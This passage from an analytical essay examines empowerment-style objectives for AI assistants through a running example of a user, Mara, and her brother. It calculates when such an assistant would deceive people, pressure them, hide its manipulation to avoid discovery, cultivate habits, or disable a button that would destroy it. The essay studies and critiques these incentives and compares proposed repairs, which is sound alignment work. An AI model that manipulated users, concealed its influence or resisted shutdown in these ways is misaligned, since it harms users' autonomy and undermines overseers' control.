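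With these four goals, the lie about the farm's accounts doesn't lower the assistant's score. It makes Mara less keen on the farm, but she would be just as likely to get it if she pursued it. If the list also included earning a steady living, the same lie could lead someone with that goal to turn down a profitable farm, and the score would fall. The score can penalise false beliefs about how to attain a listed goal, but not those that only change which goal a person adopts.

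The last row of the table is more troubling, because the assistant scores 1.70 bits by deceiving her. An accurate account of how to prepare might score just as high, and the assistant would then gain nothing extra by lying. But the score has no term for truth, so lying scores higher whenever it raises attainment more than the available honest advice does.

Because the measure favours reliability, it can also reward an assistant for narrowing a person's prospects. Suppose the assistant's coaching raises Mara's chance of becoming a vet to 0.9 but leaves her less prepared for everything else, lowering her chance of achieving each of the other three goals to 0.3. Her average chance falls from 0.5 to 0.45, but her power still rises slightly, from 0 to log₂ (0.81 + 3 × 0.09) ≈ 0.11 bits, even if she never wanted to be a vet.

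The score also depends on how finely the designers divide the goals. If they list veterinary work in eight different towns as eight goals, improving Mara's prospects as a vet counts eight times, while improving her prospects on the farm counts only once. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an assistant maximising the score could exploit the choice of goals.

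All these rewards and penalties also depend on the assistant's own model of people. If the model wrongly predicts that Mara will check every deadline herself, the assistant expects no penalty for misstating them. Heitzig and Potham call for independent testing partly because training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, especially of human behaviour.

Adding up scores over time does not bring back the incentive to change Mara's goal, at least in the 2025 version. The running total of capacity rewarded talking her out of the farm because it used her actual probability of signing. In the 2025 version, the assistant instead forecasts her behaviour by assuming that every goal on the list is equally likely. If the list contains the farm and the four careers from the earlier example, the assistant expects her to sign with probability 0.2, whatever she has told it, so talking her out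 of the farm would not change the forecast.

The drawback of this protection is that the assistant plans for someone who differs from Mara in the most important respect, how likely she is to sign. Her real probability of signing is 0.7. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could instead learn people's actual goals, but its forecast would then depend on those goals again.

### Planting false beliefs about other people

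In both papers, Heitzig and Potham predict that such an assistant might deceive people by giving them false beliefs about one another's behaviour, if it can and if the truth would lower attainment. The 2025 paper illustrates this with a two-person game, which the following story adapts.

Mara and her brother Jonas each have a plan they want their parents to pay for. Each can press their case or hold back, without knowing what the other will do.

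| | Jonas presses | Jonas holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Mara presses** | Each succeeds with probability 1/6 | Mara succeeds for certain, Jonas with probability 1/3 |
| **Mara holds back** | Jonas succeeds for certain, Mara with probability 1/3 | Each succeeds with probability 3/4 |

Each person does better by holding back if they expect the other to press, since 1/3 is more than 1/6, and by pressing if they expect the other to hold back. So if both predict each other correctly, one presses and the other holds back. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, their combined power is then −log₂ (1 + 9) ≈ −3.32 bits.

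The assistant can do better by telling each person that the other will press. Both then hold back, and each succeeds with probability 3/4. Their combined power is −log₂ (16/9 + 16/9) ≈ −1.83 bits, so deceiving both gains about 1.5 bits.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that the larger total might justify the deception. The 2026 paper lists the manipulation of beliefs among several effects that occur only when they increase aggregate power, and concludes that it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable. This view has some support here, because neither sibling has lost an option or changed their goal, and each has a better chance than they expected when they held back. Both are also better off than if a fair coin toss decided who presses, which would give each of them a 2/3 chance.

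However, the argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on the score whose adequacy is in doubt to evaluate the deception. Also, not everyone gains compared with the outcome under correct beliefs. If Mara would have been the one to press, the lie cuts her chance from 1 to 3/4. This helps her brother, but she doesn't know she is giving anything up and might have refused if asked.

The example also leaves out some honest ways to cooperate. A mediator could choose a plan at random and privately tell each sibling only their own part. Suppose the mediator tells both to hold back in a quarter of cases, and otherwise tells one, chosen at random, to press and the other to hold back. Neither sibling then gains by disobeying, and each succeeds about 69 per cent of the time, which is still below 75 per cent. A binding agreement that both will hold back would achieve 75 per cent without a lie.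 The assistant would then be indifferent between arranging the agreement and lying, unless one option was quicker.

Deception may also fail the next time. When Mara and Jonas find out that both held back, each may expect the other to hold back again. Both would then press, and each would succeed with probability 1/6, the worst result in the game. A far-sighted assistant with a good model of people would take this into account and might not lie to siblings who deal with each other every year, but it would have less reason to be honest with strangers who meet once.

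On most of the accounts of manipulation described earlier, the lie is manipulative even if it helps. It gives the siblings false beliefs without their knowledge, and the assistant would have chosen a different message if it had scored higher. The lie does not bypass their reasoning, though, because it works only if both siblings respond sensibly to what they have heard.

Heitzig and Potham's prediction applies only if the assistant can deceive people. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether language models could induce beliefs in others by planning and acting, and found false beliefs harder to induce than true ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. At that ratio, a model that succeeded with 75 per cent of true beliefs would succeed with roughly a third of false ones. People also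 found false beliefs harder to induce, and the size of the difference varied between models. The result suggests that deception is clearly possible, though less reliable than telling the truth.

Heitzig and Potham propose penalising inaccurate beliefs as a possible remedy. Without an addition like this, the objective discourages only lies that make people less likely to attain their goals.

### Incentives to help people reason

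Goal-based power gives the assistant some reasons to communicate well that capacity does not, because its model of people allows for mistakes. In one version of the model, a person choosing among k options, one of which attains their goal, picks the right one with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

As in the theorem about effective empowerment, a person with a higher β chooses the better action more reliably. The scores below are for four options that each attain a different goal, with ζ = 2.

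| β | Chance of choosing the right option | Goal-based power (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | −0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.02 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.60 | 2 |

If an assistant raised β from 1 to 2, perhaps by explaining the options more clearly or waiting until the person had slept, its score would rise by about 1.16 bits. In Heitzig and Potham's model, β may depend on the state of the world, which gives the assistant an incentive to bring about states in which people reason better. They also expect the assistant to share useful information and teach skills, but they describe this as intuition and have not proved it.

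β measures only how well a person pursues a given goal. Helping Mara compare the terms of two farm contracts could raise it. Helping her ask whether she wants the farm at all, or only wants to please her parents, would not raise it unless that also made her better at pursuing some goal. Whether better reasoning of the first kind would protect her from manipulation is a separate question.

The same model gives the assistant a reason to offer fewer options. The score is highest when the number of options is about

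k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best number of options is about six. Six options give 1.09 bits, while twenty give only 0.65 because the person so often picks the wrong one. An assistant that maximised capacity would instead offer all twenty.

The objective rewards the assistant for shortening Mara's list of careers from twenty to six, which may well help her, but not for choosing the six fairly. If all twenty are equally attainable, every set of six gets the same score, including sets that leave out the career she wants most.

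A person's mistakes also give the assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who orders one of two irreversible actions and makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time. Each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent. Attainment is 0.891 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. The 2025 paper counted delay slightly differently, and its assistant asked twice.

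These figures assume that the assistant's objective counts only the person's present power. According to the 2025 paper, if the objective also counts their later power, the assistant has a reason to ask more often, because the person keeps the choice for longer. Asking Mara once whether she really means to sign is a sensible safeguard, but asking her every evening is the pressure described earlier. This objective could reward an assistant for asking quite a few more questions than accuracy requires. The assistant does eventually obey, because otherwise she could not achieve the goal at all.

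Commitments are a better safeguard. In another example from the 2025 paper, the assistant can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the assistant commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, a rational person can get whichever they want, and the score is 1 bit. If the assistant does A whichever button the person presses, the score is 0 bits. If it plans to respond to the buttons but hasn't told the person which does what, the person can only guess, and the score is log₂ (2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit. The assistant therefore has a strong incentive to label the buttons accurately.

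The 2025 model strengthens this incentive by assuming that people expect the worst action the assistant has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption because of the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic. The 2026 paper proves that if a rational person allows for every action the assistant has not ruled out, the assistant can do no better than commit to the plan it would have followed anyway. The incentive applies only to what the assistant says about its own future behaviour, so the assistant could still lie to Mara about Jonas.

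### What the gridworld test shows

Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a small grid. A locked door separated a simulated person from the cell they wanted to reach, and only the assistant could fetch the key. The assistant did not know the person's goal and treated every open cell as a possible goal.

In the first phase of training, the program learned how the person would move towards each possible goal. In the second, it held that behaviour fixed while the assistant learned to increase the person's power. In all five runs, each with a different random seed, the assistant picked up the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

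This shows that the assistant can discover a useful sequence of actions without knowing the person's goal. But it is weak evidence for preferring goal-based power to capacity. When every open cell counts as a goal, unlocking the door increases both the number of reachable places and the number of attainable goals, so an assistant that maximised capacity would probably have learned much the same sequence.

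Like the earlier simulations, the test gives no evidence about persuasion, because the assistant could not speak and nothing it did could change how the simulated person pursued a goal. The 2026 paper adds no experiment and leaves empirical work to a companion paper.

### Whether the assistant could shape habits

An assistant that could affect behaviour might also change people's habits. In the model of human behaviour that both papers describe, people sometimes deliberate and sometimes act from habit, and their habits may depend on the state of the world. The 2026 paper also notes that the assistant's past actions help determine that state. The assistant might therefore cultivate habits that raise its score. Heitzig and Potham do not predict this. It is an inference from their model, and the following calculation is an original illustration.

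Suppose that signing leaves Mara with one attainable outcome, the farm, while waiting leaves her with four careers. For one person, and with suitable values for the remaining parameters, maximising the long-term score means minimising a running total of penalties. The penalty at each moment is 1 divided by the sum of squared attainment values, so it is smallest when many goals are attainable. With later penalties discounted by 0.9 and all five goals equally likely in the forecast, leaving Mara alone gives

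1/5 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/4) = 0.56

Now suppose that the assistant suggests sleeping on it so often that, half the time, Mara postpones a binding decision out of habit. If she pursued the farm, she would now get it with probability 0.5, so the first sum falls from 5 to 4.25. Her forecast probability of signing falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the total becomes

1/4.25 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/4) ≈ 0.53

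The total penalty is lower, so the assistant has a reason to encourage the habit. Removing the farm would lower it further, to about 0.48. Both results come from the heavy penalty on moments when a person has few attainable goals. Heitzig and Potham introduced that penalty to protect people from losing power.

The 2025 paper gives an example of the same aversion, in which the assistant can provide someone with a pill that causes a permanent coma. With the paper's figures for a far-sighted assistant and a person who has many options, the assistant provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at each step is below about one in a million. Few people would object to that, but the calculation depends only on how many goals the person can still attain afterwards, so the assistant would also be averse, more mildly, to commitments that people have good reasons to make.

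Whether the assistant has a reason to make Mara postpone signing therefore depends on how its model represents the change in her. The score stays the same if the model represents her as now wanting a different career, but it can rise if the model represents her as someone who still might want the farm and has become reluctant to sign. The same week of conversations could fit either description, and the axioms don't determine which one the designers should use.

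A similar incentive could affect the person's control over the assistant. Heitzig and Potham find that the assistant would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently remove the power that its help gives them. In one simulation, it kept the pause button working only if the chance that the person would press it at each opportunity was below about 1 in 11. The model treats that chance as fixed, but an assistant that could talk to the person might keep the button working and lower the chance that they press it.

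## Reasons against steering that the objective can supply

None of the scores described so far includes a term for honesty. An assistant that maximises one of them could still have an instrumental reason not to manipulate people, if manipulation would lower the score.

Jacob Cannell uses reasons of this type to defend empowerment in his essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He compares the objective to the golden rule, because an AI that maximises your empowerment does what you would want if you were selfish or sufficiently far-sighted. Cannell accepts that such an AI might use "clever words" to move people towards greater empowerment, and might eventually change their minds more deeply, but he expects these changes to serve their long-term interests. On this view, harmful manipulation would reduce the empowerment the AI is meant to maximise, because people cannot make good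 use of their options if they reason badly, believe falsehoods, distrust their adviser or depend on a helper that may fail.

### Damage to reasoning and beliefs

Klyubin's measure of empowerment, channel capacity, does not fall when someone's reasoning gets worse, since it corresponds in a sense to a fully rational person, as Heitzig and Potham remark.

Cannell identifies a related flaw in simple channel capacity. Some fairly short sequences of characters, typed into a computer now, would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Simple channel capacity counts that money as already yours, even though you can't work out what to type. He suggests counting only the states an agent could realistically reach, given its limits as a physical system. A measure like this would fall if Mara became worse at reasoning or believed a deadline was later than it was.

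It is hard to decide what "realistically" excludes. The measure has to leave out options Mara can't work out but keep those she merely doesn't want. Otherwise it turns into effective empowerment and rewards indecision. If the assistant has frightened her so badly about debt that she can't bring herself to read the farm contract, it is unclear whether the contract is an option she can't work out or one she doesn't want.

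Suppose the designers solve this problem. The following figures are an original illustration. At each later step, Mara faces a separate choice between two options. If she reasons well, she always gets the option she intends, and the choice is worth 1 bit. If the assistant's methods leave her so anxious that she picks the wrong option a tenth of the time, the choice is worth 0.53 bits. Talking her out of signing gained 1.08 bits. With the same discount factor of 0.9, two steps of anxiety reduce the total by 0.80 bits, which still leaves the assistant with a net gain. Three steps reduce it by 1.14 bits, which leaves a net loss, and permanent anxiety would reduce it by about 4.2 bits.

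Lasting damage can therefore deter the assistant where brief damage does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Cholbi suggests that manipulation may wear down people's resistance to temptation until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. If a night's sleep restores Mara's resistance, an evening of nagging reduces her empowerment only slightly. Some influences do no damage. The doctor in Gorin's Futile Treatment case exploited a bias that his patient already had, and she presumably reasoned as well afterwards as before.

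A false belief may last longer than a bad mood, but it harms Mara only if she later needs the truth. The lie about the farm's accounts does her no harm if she takes up a career and never thinks about those accounts again, but it does harm her if her parents later ask her for a loan.

Designers could also remove this penalty by accident. Some advocates say an AI should calculate empowerment from its own, more accurate model of the world, as a parent fences off a staircase regardless of what the toddler believes about stairs. This makes sense for toddlers, but a score calculated only from the assistant's beliefs does not fall when Mara's beliefs become false.

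Damage to the user's reasoning may even help the assistant. The encyclopedia entry notes that gaslighting, which makes people doubt their own judgement, may leave them more vulnerable to further manipulation. If steering increases the running total of capacity, a user who is easier to steer allows a larger increase, which offsets some of the loss from the damage.

### What discovery costs

If Mara finds out that the assistant has manipulated her, she may stop relying on it and lose whatever its help added. Suppose that this loss comes to 3 bits. Since steering gains 1.08 bits, the risk deters the assistant only if

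chance of discovery × 3 > 1.08

which means a chance above 36 per cent. This assumes that the assistant keeps the gain even when Mara finds out. If she finds out in time to go back to her original inclination, the gain disappears too, and the threshold falls to 1.08/4.08, or about 26 per cent.

The assistant could also have advised her honestly. In the earlier example, candid advice scored 1.90 bits, a selection of sound arguments 2.17 and a lie about the accounts 2.62. The lie gains only 0.72 bits over candid advice, so a 24 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter it. Selecting arguments gains 0.27 bits, and a 9 per cent chance of discovery would deter that.

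But omissions are harder to detect than lies. If Mara would discover the lie 30 per cent of the time and the omission 5 per cent of the time, the lie scores 1.72 bits and the selected arguments score 2.02, while candid advice still scores 1.90. The risk of discovery then stops the assistant from lying, but it still chooses the selected arguments over candid advice.

The objective rewards concealment for the same reason. Each cut of ten percentage points in the chance of discovery is worth 0.3 bits, so the assistant has a reason to prefer methods that leave no trace, or to discourage Mara from talking to people who know the farm. Cannell expects that people will find it very hard to tell from a powerful AI's words and actions whether it seeks their empowerment or its own.

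The loss of 3 bits assumes that the assistant's help would have added a third of a bit at every later step. If the designers lowered the discount factor to 0.7 to match an impatient user, the same help would be worth only 0.78 bits, while steering would gain 0.84, so even certain discovery would not deter the assistant. Mara might also forgive the assistant. Noggle observes that ordinarily moral people, who would never steal from one another, often manipulate their friends and loved ones. If discovery usually ended these relationships, people would presumably manipulate each other less.

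The deterrent is much stronger if discoveries become public. Suppose that the assistant uses one method on 1,000 people like Mara, the objective adds up their scores, and a single discovery makes all of them stop relying on it. Steering gains 1,080 bits and exposure loses 3,000, so the assistant scores higher by not steering if the chance that anyone finds out is above 36 per cent. The chance is that high even if each person has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of noticing. The trust argument is therefore strongest for a widely used assistant whose conversations outsiders can examine.

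Distrust gives the assistant a reason not to steer only if it also lowers the score. A single calculation of Mara's capacity does not fall when she distrusts the assistant, because she can still consult it even if she never does so again. Distrust lowers a score only if the score depends on what she actually does or on a model of how she behaves. The running total depends on what she actually does, but it is also the version that rewarded steering.

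Heitzig and Potham suggest a related reason for honesty. They expect their assistant to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, because people assume when they plan that others will follow them. Truthfulness seems likely to be one of these norms. They offer this hypothesis without formal analysis, and their paper also predicts that the assistant might mislead people about one another. Norms are also much clearer about lying than about the order in which an adviser should list four careers.

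### Dependence on an assistant that may fail

An assistant that does Mara's thinking for her leaves her less able to cope if it breaks down. Heitzig and Potham say that they would have to add something to their objective to discourage such dependence. They propose making the assistant assume that, at each step, its probability of breaking down is greater than 1 − γ, where γ is its discount factor.

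The following example is original to this report and uses a simple discounted sum of bits instead of Heitzig and Potham's full formula. Suppose that Mara has 2 bits of power at each step while she depends on the assistant, and 0.5 after it fails permanently. If the assistant instead taught her to manage without it, she would have 1.8 bits while it worked and 1.5 afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, dependence scores 20 bits and teaching scores 18 if the assistant never fails. Teaching scores higher once the chance of failure exceeds about 2.2 per cent per step. Under Heitzig and Potham's condition, the chance would be above 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, teaching scores 16.6 bits and dependence scores 12.9.

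They also propose a harsher assumption, that the assistant may become corrupted and start to minimise human power. They do not apply this assumption to manipulation, but it may provide the most promising instrumental reason against manipulating people. A user who believes whatever the assistant tells her, or who reliably gives in to pressure, would be in danger if the assistant turned against her. An assistant that planned for its own corruption would therefore have a reason to leave people able to resist it.

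Even so, this reason applies only to influence that leaves Mara more susceptible. Seeing one faint picture of a distant city probably doesn't have that effect, but candid advice could if it proved so reliable that she stopped checking it.

### Limiting how hard the assistant maximises

Heitzig and Potham's assistant chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βᵣ × Q). Q is the action's expected long-term score, and βᵣ sets how strongly the assistant favours higher scores. A low βᵣ is meant to limit the harm when the measure of power misses something, as it may when the assistant steers someone.

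With Mara's totals and only two actions available, the rule makes the assistant 2^(1.08βᵣ) times as likely to steer her as to leave her alone, because steering gains 1.08 bits. It steers her about 98 per cent of the time at βᵣ = 5, 68 per cent at βᵣ = 1, and 52 per cent at βᵣ = 0.1. Lowering βᵣ makes steering less frequent but never less likely than leaving her alone, because steering still has the higher score.

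A low βᵣ may help even less when the assistant can choose among more messages. At βᵣ = 0 it picks at random, so if it had six messages, one for each influence, it would send something other than candid advice five times in six. Lowering βᵣ also weakens its tendency to do helpful things, because the rule does not distinguish between sources of a higher score.

The designers could instead set a floor on the score. Heitzig and Potham mention this option, in which the assistant pursues some other aim and must only keep long-term power from falling. The assistant would get no reward for exceeding the floor, so the incentive to keep raising Mara's total would disappear. But if the designers set the floor at 1.54 bits, the total for leaving her alone, the assistant could still talk her out of signing, and it could not give her the candid answer about the farm, because that answer lowered the total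 to 1.18.

### How the reasons apply to the six influences

The table assumes that the score reflects worse reasoning, false beliefs, distrust and dependence, and that the assistant uses each influence on Mara as described earlier. It leaves out soft maximisation, which doesn't distinguish between methods with the same score.

| Influence | Damage to reasoning | Mistaken or missing beliefs | Loss of trust | Dependence |
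|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed cue | None likely from a single cue | None | Unlikely, because she doesn't notice it | None |
| Slanted framing | Little, because it uses a bias she already has | Small, unless she goes on overrating the risk | Unlikely, because the figure is true | None |
| False belief | None directly | Costly if she needs the fact later | Costly if she is likely to check | Only if she stops checking |
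| Pressure | Costly if it wears her down for long | None | Likely, because she can see what it is doing | Costly if she gets used to giving in |
| Selected sound arguments | None | Costly if she later needs the missing survey | Unlikely, because omissions are hard to spot | Only if she leaves all research to the assistant |
| Candid advice | None | None | None, and it may build trust | Only if she stops deciding for herself |

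These reasons are strongest against prolonged pressure and against lies that Mara will probably discover or act on again. The objective may supply no reason against a single unnoticed cue, a slanted figure or a set of sound arguments chosen from one side. Repetition would change this in some cases. Months of slanted figures, for example, could distort her general sense of risk and give her more chances to notice a pattern. But a decision such as whether to sign for the farm may come only once, and one slanted figure could settle it.

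### Promoting control and honouring it

A large enough gain can outweigh all of these reasons against manipulation. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value, which means bringing about as much of it as possible, from honouring it, which means respecting it in one's own conduct even if less of it exists as a result. Someone who promotes honesty may tell one lie to prevent five others, while someone who honours honesty will not.

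A capacity-based objective makes an assistant promote people's control over their lives. Suppose Mara's brother Jonas is about to join a sales scheme that would tie up his savings and leave him no real choices for the next five steps. If he stays out, he will have 2 bits of choice at each of those steps, worth 7.37 bits in total at a discount factor of 0.9. A candid warning would keep him out with probability 0.4, while a false story that the police are about to arrest the organisers would do so with probability 0.9.

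The warning therefore scores 2.95 bits and the lie scores 6.63. The assistant manipulates Jonas because the lie leaves him with more control later. The lie scores 3.69 bits more, so the assistant would tell it even if Jonas were certain to find out afterwards and the loss of trust lowered the lie's score by 3 bits.

Subtracting points for manipulation would not necessarily prevent this. The people running the scheme might also pressure recruits every week, in which case an assistant that minimised total manipulation would deceive Jonas once to spare him dozens of later episodes. The designers would need a rule about the assistant's own conduct to prevent that deception.

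### Whether the trade-off can be right

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can defend the lie. If manipulation is bad because it reduces people's control, then an assistant that refuses to lie to Jonas leaves him with less control than the lie would. Jonas also receives both the harm and the benefit of the lie, so nobody else gains at his expense. Cannell's golden rule supports the lie too, since a sufficiently far-sighted Jonas might want the assistant to do whatever kept him out.

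The case resembles Irving's manipulation of Tonya to keep her from returning to an abusive partner, which few people would condemn. A consequentialist can agree that an honest method is better when it works equally well, because it avoids the side effects of manipulation.

Irving was helping Tonya keep to a decision she had already made herself, whereas the golden rule replaces Jonas's decision to join with one he would make if he cared more about the distant future. A manipulator might want to bring about that kind of change.

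The probabilities of 0.4 and 0.9 are also the assistant's own estimates. If it underestimates how well candid warnings work, it will judge deception necessary more often than it is. A careful consequentialist might therefore want the assistant to follow a firm rule against manipulation, even if a few people like Jonas fare worse as a result. Designers would then have a good reason to build in the rule, but that reason would not come from the assistant's score.

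Kantians reject the calculation itself. Thomas Hill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds in Kant's account of respect the idea that "one should try to reason with others rather than to manipulate them". According to *Respectful Lying* (2016), Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill hold that respecting a person's autonomy means treating her in ways she could consent to. Jonas cannot consent to hearing the police story, however much control he has afterwards, because it works only while he doesn't know what the assistant is doing.

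Keeping Jonas's reasoning intact does not prevent manipulation if Massimo Renzo is right that manipulators make use of that reasoning. The police story works only if Jonas thinks clearly, since he has to infer that a scheme whose organisers face arrest is a bad place for his savings.

*Respectful Lying* argues against Korsgaard and O'Neill that lying to an innocent and competent person can sometimes respect her autonomy. Lying to Jonas might well be an example if he had asked the assistant beforehand to tell him anything, true or false, that would keep him out of such schemes, because the lie would then carry out his own instruction. An assistant that steers Mara towards waiting has no such instruction from her.

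A Kantian rule also needs careful drafting. The encyclopedia entry warns that Kant's idea of rational agency is so intellectual that following it closely might rule out any appeal to emotion. Under such a rule, the assistant could tell Jonas the scheme's failure rate but might not be allowed to play him a recording of a former recruit in tears, even though the recording could help him see what he was risking.

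### Buss's doubt about autonomy

Both sides so far have assumed that manipulation undermines autonomy or control. Sarah Buss accepts that people sometimes have an obligation not to manipulate one another, but argues that this obligation "has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Her argument that manipulators leave the choice with their targets closely resembles the reasoning behind a capacity score. She also gives courtship as an example of manipulation that an autonomous person would accept.

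Martin and Strudler (2012) reply with the case of Cordelia, who falls in love with Johannes after he deceives her about himself. She sees her choice as an expression of her deepest values, but they argue that only a man who fitted her false picture of him could have satisfied those values, so a choice that came from the deception was not autonomous. The argument is persuasive about lies but harder to extend to the slanted figure about farm closures, which gave Mara a true description of the risk.

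The encyclopedia entry responds to Buss's point about courtship by suggesting that people may reasonably welcome the manipulation it involves without welcoming every other kind, so the cases they would accept may be the ones that are not wrong.

If Buss is right, a capacity score can ignore steering without failing to protect autonomy. That wouldn't make it an adequate objective, because Buss keeps the obligation not to manipulate and bases it on something else, which a measure of control may not include. Trust is one possible basis. Greenspan treats offences against autonomy and against trust as partial explanations of why manipulation is wrong, and thinks they support each other. An assistant that deceives Jonas breaches his trust when it tells him the story, whether or not he finds out, but the trust calculation above includes only the loss if he discovers the deception.

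### When instrumental reasons would be enough

Instrumental reasons would be enough to prevent manipulation only if every manipulation that could raise the score carried an expected penalty larger than its advantage over the best honest alternative. The score would have to fall when Mara reasoned worse, believed something false or lost trust in the assistant, but not when she became sure of what she wanted. The assistant would have to predict these penalties accurately, even when an inaccurate prediction would favour its plan, and hiding the manipulation would have to be harder than avoiding it.

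Designers can make discovery more likely by having conversations independently examined, and they can give the assistant more reason to avoid creating dependence by having it plan for its own failure. How much these measures help is an empirical question, and the 36 per cent threshold is not an estimate of how often people notice that an assistant has manipulated them.

These reasons are enough only if it is also morally acceptable to manipulate someone when the manipulation does no lasting damage, is never discovered and leaves the person with more control. Some consequentialists would accept that. Anyone who thinks the assistant wrongs Mara by showing her faint pictures of distant cities, even once and even if she is glad she waited, needs an objective in which how she came to her preference matters in its own right.

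## Ways to make the objective register how preferences form

Designers could keep the capacity score but give the assistant no credit for changing Mara's preferences. Or they could write a separate rule about how it may influence her, regardless of the score. Researchers have proposed several repairs that fall between these two. Most come from work on recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a user sees, so they need adapting to a capacity-based objective. The calculations about Mara in this section are original illustrations.

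### Giving no credit for effects that run through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if designers would struggle to say what they want for it and deliberate action could easily damage it. People's preferences are their main example. They train an agent on how its actions affect the score, excluding any effects that pass through the delicate part. To do this, the designer picks a default action, estimates how the delicate part would develop after it, and scores every other action as though the delicate part had developed that way.

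In one of their examples, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent scores each plan as though the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way round.

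Mara's running total of capacity was 2.8 − 1.8q bits, where q is her probability of signing. Suppose the default action is to leave her alone, which makes q 0.7. The calculation now uses 0.7 whatever the assistant says, so the total is always 1.54 bits. The assistant gains nothing by using any of the six influences to change her mind. The candid answer about the farm, which used to reduce the total by 0.36 bits, no longer reduces it.

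However, letting the signing deadline pass still scores 1.80 bits, because it affects Mara's options rather than her preferences. This is now the assistant's best plan, so the repair removes the assistant's reason to steer her but not its reason to obstruct her. Using a single capacity for both steps would avoid this, but the repair is unnecessary with that score.

The assistant may still change preferences as a side effect, so Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They tested the method on simulated recommender systems whose users became more interested in whatever they saw. Preferences still drifted, but less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences a little. An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already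 like, which strengthens those preferences whether or not the objective rewards it.

The paper suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions. This argument applies less well to someone who spends a week discussing an unfamiliar decision with one trusted assistant.

Designers must also decide whether to treat beliefs as delicate. If they do, an assistant scored on how well Mara could attain her goals gets no credit for telling her the correct deadline, because this helps her by changing what she believes. If they don't, the assistant can still earn credit for false encouragement that makes her persevere. The score is also difficult to estimate, because experiments alone cannot identify the effects the method needs beyond a single step. Designers therefore have to rely on simulations or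 further assumptions about how Mara would have thought if the assistant had acted differently.

### Penalising a shift in preferences

A stronger fix is to penalise changes to someone's preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues train a model on records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. The model predicts how a new recommender would change people's preferences. The researchers then compare the predicted changes with "safe shifts", which are changes the designers are willing to trust.

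One paper on recommender systems uses two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would develop if the recommender chose at random, which the paper calls natural preference shifts. During training, the recommender is rewarded for an item according to how much the user values it now and how much the user would have valued it under each baseline. It therefore earns less reward for content that appeals only to users whose preferences it has already changed.

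In simulations, a recommender trained only on long-term engagement scored 7.49 by users' current preferences, −0.08 by their initial preferences and −1.09 by their natural ones. A second recommender, trained on the sum of all three scores, scored 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, as expected, but engagement fell by about 30 per cent. The researchers designed the simulated users so that manipulating them would increase engagement, so the results do not show how often real recommenders manipulate users.

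A simple penalty in Mara's case would subtract 2 bits times the change in her probability of signing. The table compares this penalty with the path-specific repair. Its second column gives the probability that she would sign if she still could.

| What the assistant does | Chance of signing | No repair (bits) | No credit through preferences (bits) | Penalty for shifting preferences (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
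| Leaves her alone | 0.7 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Answers candidly that the farm is doing well | 0.9 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 0.78 |
| Candidly advises her to wait | 0.5 | 1.90 | 1.54 | 1.50 |
| Gives selected sound arguments for waiting | 0.35 | 2.17 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Lies about the accounts | 0.1 | 2.62 | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Lets the deadline pass | 0.7 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Any penalty above 1.8 bits per unit of probability removes the assistant's reason to talk Mara out of signing. But the penalty applies to all six influences in proportion to how much they sway her, so candid advice that changes her mind is penalised more than nagging that barely affects her. The candid answer about the farm now lowers the assistant's score by 0.76 bits instead of 0.36. The penalty therefore discourages the assistant from telling her anything important, and if it cannot affect the deadline, it scores highest by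 telling her nothing that might change her mind.

The baseline causes a further problem. Suppose that without the assistant, Mara's parents would press her every Sunday until her chance of signing reached 0.9. If the designers use that as the natural baseline, the assistant scores 1.14 bits if her chance stays at 0.7 and 1.18 bits if it rises to 0.9, so it has a small reason to press her too.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that the right baseline depends on the setting, and suggest that for an educational assistant it might be a human tutor. They also warn that comparing with no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. They propose limits on how much and how quickly an assistant may change preferences. A limit of 0.1 on changes to Mara's probability of signing would let the assistant lower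 it from 0.7 to 0.6 by any means, for a gain of 0.18 bits.

Their formula compares average preferences with and without the assistant, so it misses changes to individuals that cancel out. For example, if 100 people, like Mara, would each sign with probability 0.7, an assistant that made 70 of them certain to sign and 30 certain to refuse would change everyone but leave the average the same.

### Eight objectives for people whose preferences change

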